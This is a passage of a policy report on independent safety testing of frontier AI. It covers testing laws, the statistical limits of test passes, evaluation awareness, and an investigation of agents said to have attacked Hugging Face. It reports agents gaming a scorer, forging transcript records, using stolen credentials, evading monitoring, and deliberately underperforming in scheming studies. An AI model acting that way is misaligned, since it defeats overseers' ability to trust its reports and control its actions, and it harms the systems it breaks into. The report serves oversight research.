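When access is voluntary, a company may share more with a tester that it trusts and that can't fine it. British and American testers have found flaws this way. However, access is least certain when a company has the most to hide. The Commission can now compel access, but companies may respond through their lawyers instead of having their engineers help.

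China requires state review before public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a technical standard, either the company or a third party it hires can do the assessment, using large sets of test questions. Officials can then test the service themselves.

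China is stricter than any American state in one respect, because a company needs the authorities' agreement before it launches a model. But the tests mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. A national safety framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. The launch rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

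### Did public worry lead to these laws?

Most of these measures began too early for the 2026 agent incidents to have been their original cause. Illinois's Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and its House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act came less than two weeks after the attack, but the June draft already contained IVOs.

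California lawmakers had worked on the idea for longer. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 813 cleared its first committee in April 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. CNBC reports that Fathom also helped draft the FRONTIER Act. These bills fit Kingdon's account, in which specialists prepare a solution before events create an opening for it.

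Events may still have helped SB 813 become law. On the day Newsom signed it, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that "just this week" people had learned of AI's threat to humanity (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). He also blamed inaction in Washington. The bill had already passed its final vote, 37 to 0, on 30 August, so that week's news could have influenced only Newsom's decision to sign it.

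Other sponsors have based their arguments on general danger and trust. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where government safeguards let "everyday people" trust a new technology, the Daily Herald reports. He appealed to public concern but did not cite a poll. Obernolte spoke of catastrophic risk, but also of clear rules for developers and keeping the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

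Company support probably made these votes easier. OpenAI endorsed California's bills and, according to its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it backed the IVO provision. One would expect a unanimous vote if voters were worried, but also if the industry had stopped objecting. Public concern gave lawmakers little reason to vote no, but specialists and companies seem to have influenced the laws' contents more than the public did.

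The idea is also spreading. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards IVOs and that Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations.

### The case against compulsory testing

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register of auditors would lead to audits of questionable quality and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses rely on audited accounts and that registered auditors could give people similar confidence in AI.

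Bennett's objection is stronger than the comparison with accounting suggests. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier safety. An auditor can still check whether a company kept a specific written promise, but judging whether its safeguards are adequate, as the FRONTIER Act would require, is much harder.

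California has partly answered the objection by requiring its agency to publish criteria for IVOs a year before the register opens. Testers also improve their methods by using them, so waiting for settled standards could mean waiting indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to start with checks of specific promises and require stricter judgements once different testers can reach similar answers.

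Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's highest tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and even a $20 million assessment would add only 0.6% to that. The larger burden may be senior engineers' time and the risk of leaks, which are harder to measure. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, argues that the size thresholds spare start-ups from red tape.

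Governments would have to pay as well. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the state's register. Though small for California, that is a lot for a scheme that might oversee only a few dozen auditors. The companies they audit would ultimately pay any fees.

The audits in Illinois and the regular assessments in the FRONTIER Act follow a schedule, and developers can release models between them. Only an emergency order would directly stop a release. The worry that testing will slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up would be serious for a law that held back each model until a tester approved it. Chinese companies also face official checks before launch, though for different reasons.

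A race with China can even strengthen the case for outside checks, because a stolen American model would help a rival more than a few weeks' delay would. Auditors can inspect how a company protects its models, but each additional person with access gives spies another possible way in, so the benefit depends on the auditor having good security.

Some opponents of the federal bill want more regulation. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, says that the draft's limits on state law drew substantial criticism. If Congress overrides the states and then funds the new Under Secretary poorly, companies could face less scrutiny than before. Supporters answer that one national standard would let developers avoid following many different state laws.

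President Trump prefers to leave outside testing to the companies. He signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025 and has since praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. Voluntary testing can adapt faster than a law, and it led to OpenAI's four pilots within about two months of the White House Accord. But the company decides which testers to admit, what they may see and whether to invite them back. A legal duty would leave fewer of those decisions to the company, which has the most to lose from a bad result.

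## How much can outside testing establish, and does it change decisions?

Outside testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can rarely show that a model is safe. Developers have fixed some of the problems that outsiders found. However, researchers who examined 179 serious findings could link only 25 of them to a specific public response.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

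A model passes a safety test if testers don't catch it doing something dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which showed that it could. Ten unsuccessful attempts would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because the model might have succeeded on the eleventh, or with better tools.

A failing result can also mislead. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers sometimes train models on the test questions and answers, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Testers can read the record of a suspicious success and work out what happened, but they have no record of an attack that the model could have made and didn't.

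Statistics also limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of misbehaving in any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, so the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 2%, this is about 0.2%, so a clean record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If *p* is 0.5%, it is about 22%, so a clean record is only weak evidence against that rate.

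Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution to (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.99%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
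|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A behaviour too rare to show up in a test can still matter when a company runs a model many times. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If one agent in 1,000 looked for a way out of its test environment, a test of 300 runs would miss the behaviour about three times in four, but among 20,000 agents, about 20 would do it.

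The calculation also understates how high the failure rate could be, because runs in an AI test are rarely independent. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and repeat them. If 300 runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 30 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing in each scenario, the evidence is closer to 10 independent runs. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Agents that can communicate are even less independent, since one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do.

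More repeats would not solve this problem, but other kinds of evidence can make a pass more convincing. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. Both steps increased METR's confidence in the result, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), though the checklist depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

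### From a test score to a claim about safety

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that people should read a safety evaluation like any other experiment, asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, recommends much the same approach.

Suppose a company cites the share of requests about suicide that its model refuses as evidence that the model handles them safely. A model that refused all of them would get a perfect score but turn away people who need help. Business Standard reports that Anthropic used a similar example in a paper on gaps in safety testing published on 13 November.

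The paper also criticises tests that use a single question. In one example, a user gradually sets up a romance scam under the pretext of finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and the intention is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends simulating entire conversations and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. It also warns about using AI to mark the answers, since an AI judge may rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

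Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a larger system and then to several agents adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested.

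Short deadlines make these problems worse. SecureBio, for example, reduced the scope of its four-day Astra assessment. Testing just before launch also comes too late to prevent harm during training. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that short-term tests reveal little about how AI performs in the real world, and that governments should build oversight around continuing evaluation.

### Models that recognise a test

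A model shows evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from real use and changes its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to testers and act differently after release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test runs but only 10% of real uses as tests, it will misbehave in 0.5% of test runs and 4.5% of real uses. More test runs would make the 0.5% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 4.5%.

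For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

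The researchers could not rule out that part of the apparent thirtyfold improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its results look worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, the newer models acted harmfully only after recognising the simulation, so they might have behaved better in a real situation. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model's real conduct is worse than its test results.

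It seems to be getting harder to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in those settings. Mallen was less pessimistic about what tests can still establish. He thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to serve a goal far beyond it.

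Much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' chains of thought. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards designs without readable reasoning, and calls for minimum standards to keep reasoning readable. Apollo also wants testers to have white-box access so they can look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes.

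### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of what testers can learn with unusual access and little time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of solving a task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained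 the codes, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. The attack grew out of that effort.

Some agents also learned to tamper with the evidence by making the record show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, the recorded command was to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only obvious, small-scale trials, though more skilful forgeries would have been harder to notice.

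In a summary the next day, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents mostly tried to trick the imaginary scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and made up about 5% of the agents. It made serious mistakes in the analysis. One copy left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

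In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to protect the other agents, but were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thought that would probably change with future models, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

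Other parts of the investigation were more reliable. To check whether they had the relevant transcripts, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their collection included transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

The investigators got their collection of 1,196 transcripts only because they went back. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would tend to overstate how many agents joined the attack. After the investigators described the gap in a draft, OpenAI gave them the larger collection, chosen by a simpler search for use of the message board.

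Several questions were outside the agreed scope:

- whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern of misbehaviour;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how far the agents had penetrated the computer systems, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation had worked.

The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

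In September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to make sure that the access promised by companies would produce useful results. The investigation shows why this matters, because over a thousand unredacted transcripts helped the investigators reconstruct what the agents did, but explaining why they did it is harder. Anthropic revised its explanation of the Mythos 5 break-in after rerunning the model with altered evidence, but Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the main model this way.

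### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of developers' responses to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own policies, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

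For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments responded only slightly more often. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one involved binding action.

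The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a warning. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the tester, so Casper and his colleagues limit their conclusion to what the public record shows. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company quietly fixed a flaw or did nothing, so people who want testing because they distrust the companies would still have to rely on the companies' own account of what they fixed.

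A separate review at OpenAI shows that outsiders can be useful, but that the result is hard to confirm. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

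OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but the testers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The findings probably made the system safer, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

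By contrast, OpenAI's own tests led to a much bigger decision in September 2026. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Internal testers can examine a model earlier than outsiders, and they report to people who can stop its release.

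But one decision does not show that companies usually act on their own test results. OpenAI had failed to act on its own early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can count the published findings that got no public response, but they have no count of the findings that companies never published. The shelving also came after months of incidents and public criticism, which may have made OpenAI more cautious about the results.

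### Can testing make people too confident?

Outside testing could do harm if it reassures people without making models much safer. A customer might trust a model because independent experts had examined it, without knowing that the experts had only four days or could not test the version used inside the company. A government might postpone a law because testing seemed to be under way.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how frontier companies largely control what outside testers assess and publish, and how people interpret the results. A company can therefore choose a question it expects to answer well. The tester's report may then be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression.

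The Hugging Face investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny of one.

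Gabriel Alfour, a critic of AI evaluations, argues that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. According to Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, he sees no meaningful regulation that would stop a model because of its test results. His claim is too broad, since the European Commission can now order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it fits the American system of voluntary testing well. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) makes a similar objection to a proposed federal review that might not have been able to block a release.

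These are good reasons to distrust a simple announcement that a model "passed", but weaker reasons to stop testing. Without the Hugging Face investigation, the public would have had only the companies' accounts of the attack. The report revealed the agents' attempts to falsify records, and critics based much of their criticism on the limits it disclosed. Another LessWrong commenter acknowledged those limits but thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

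Testing may also deter carelessness, since staff who expect an outsider to read their records have a reason to follow the rules. There is little direct evidence of this in AI. Factories in Gujarat polluted less when auditors reported honestly, but a regulator there could punish the factories. The deterrent is much weaker if a developer can decline the next test.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. Even so, that evidence may be poor. An imperfect test remains useful if readers know what the testers examined and how likely they were to miss a problem.

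### What testers want to change

Most proposals would give testers more time and access, or make it harder for a company to ignore what they find:

- **Investigating causes.** METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. It published the proposal a day before agreeing to a much narrower investigation at OpenAI.
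- **Watching systems in use.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside testers have had no access to developers' live internal systems, although on-site evaluation is common in fields such as nuclear power. Long-term access would help testers check whether safeguards work day to day.
- **Following up.** The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in other industries. If METR and Redwood had been able to retest OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, the public would not have to rely on the company's statement that it had fixed the flaws.
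- **Combining tests with other checks.** The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model is safe in real use. It recommended using them alongside incident reporting and monitoring after release, which can catch rare failures that a few hundred test runs would miss.
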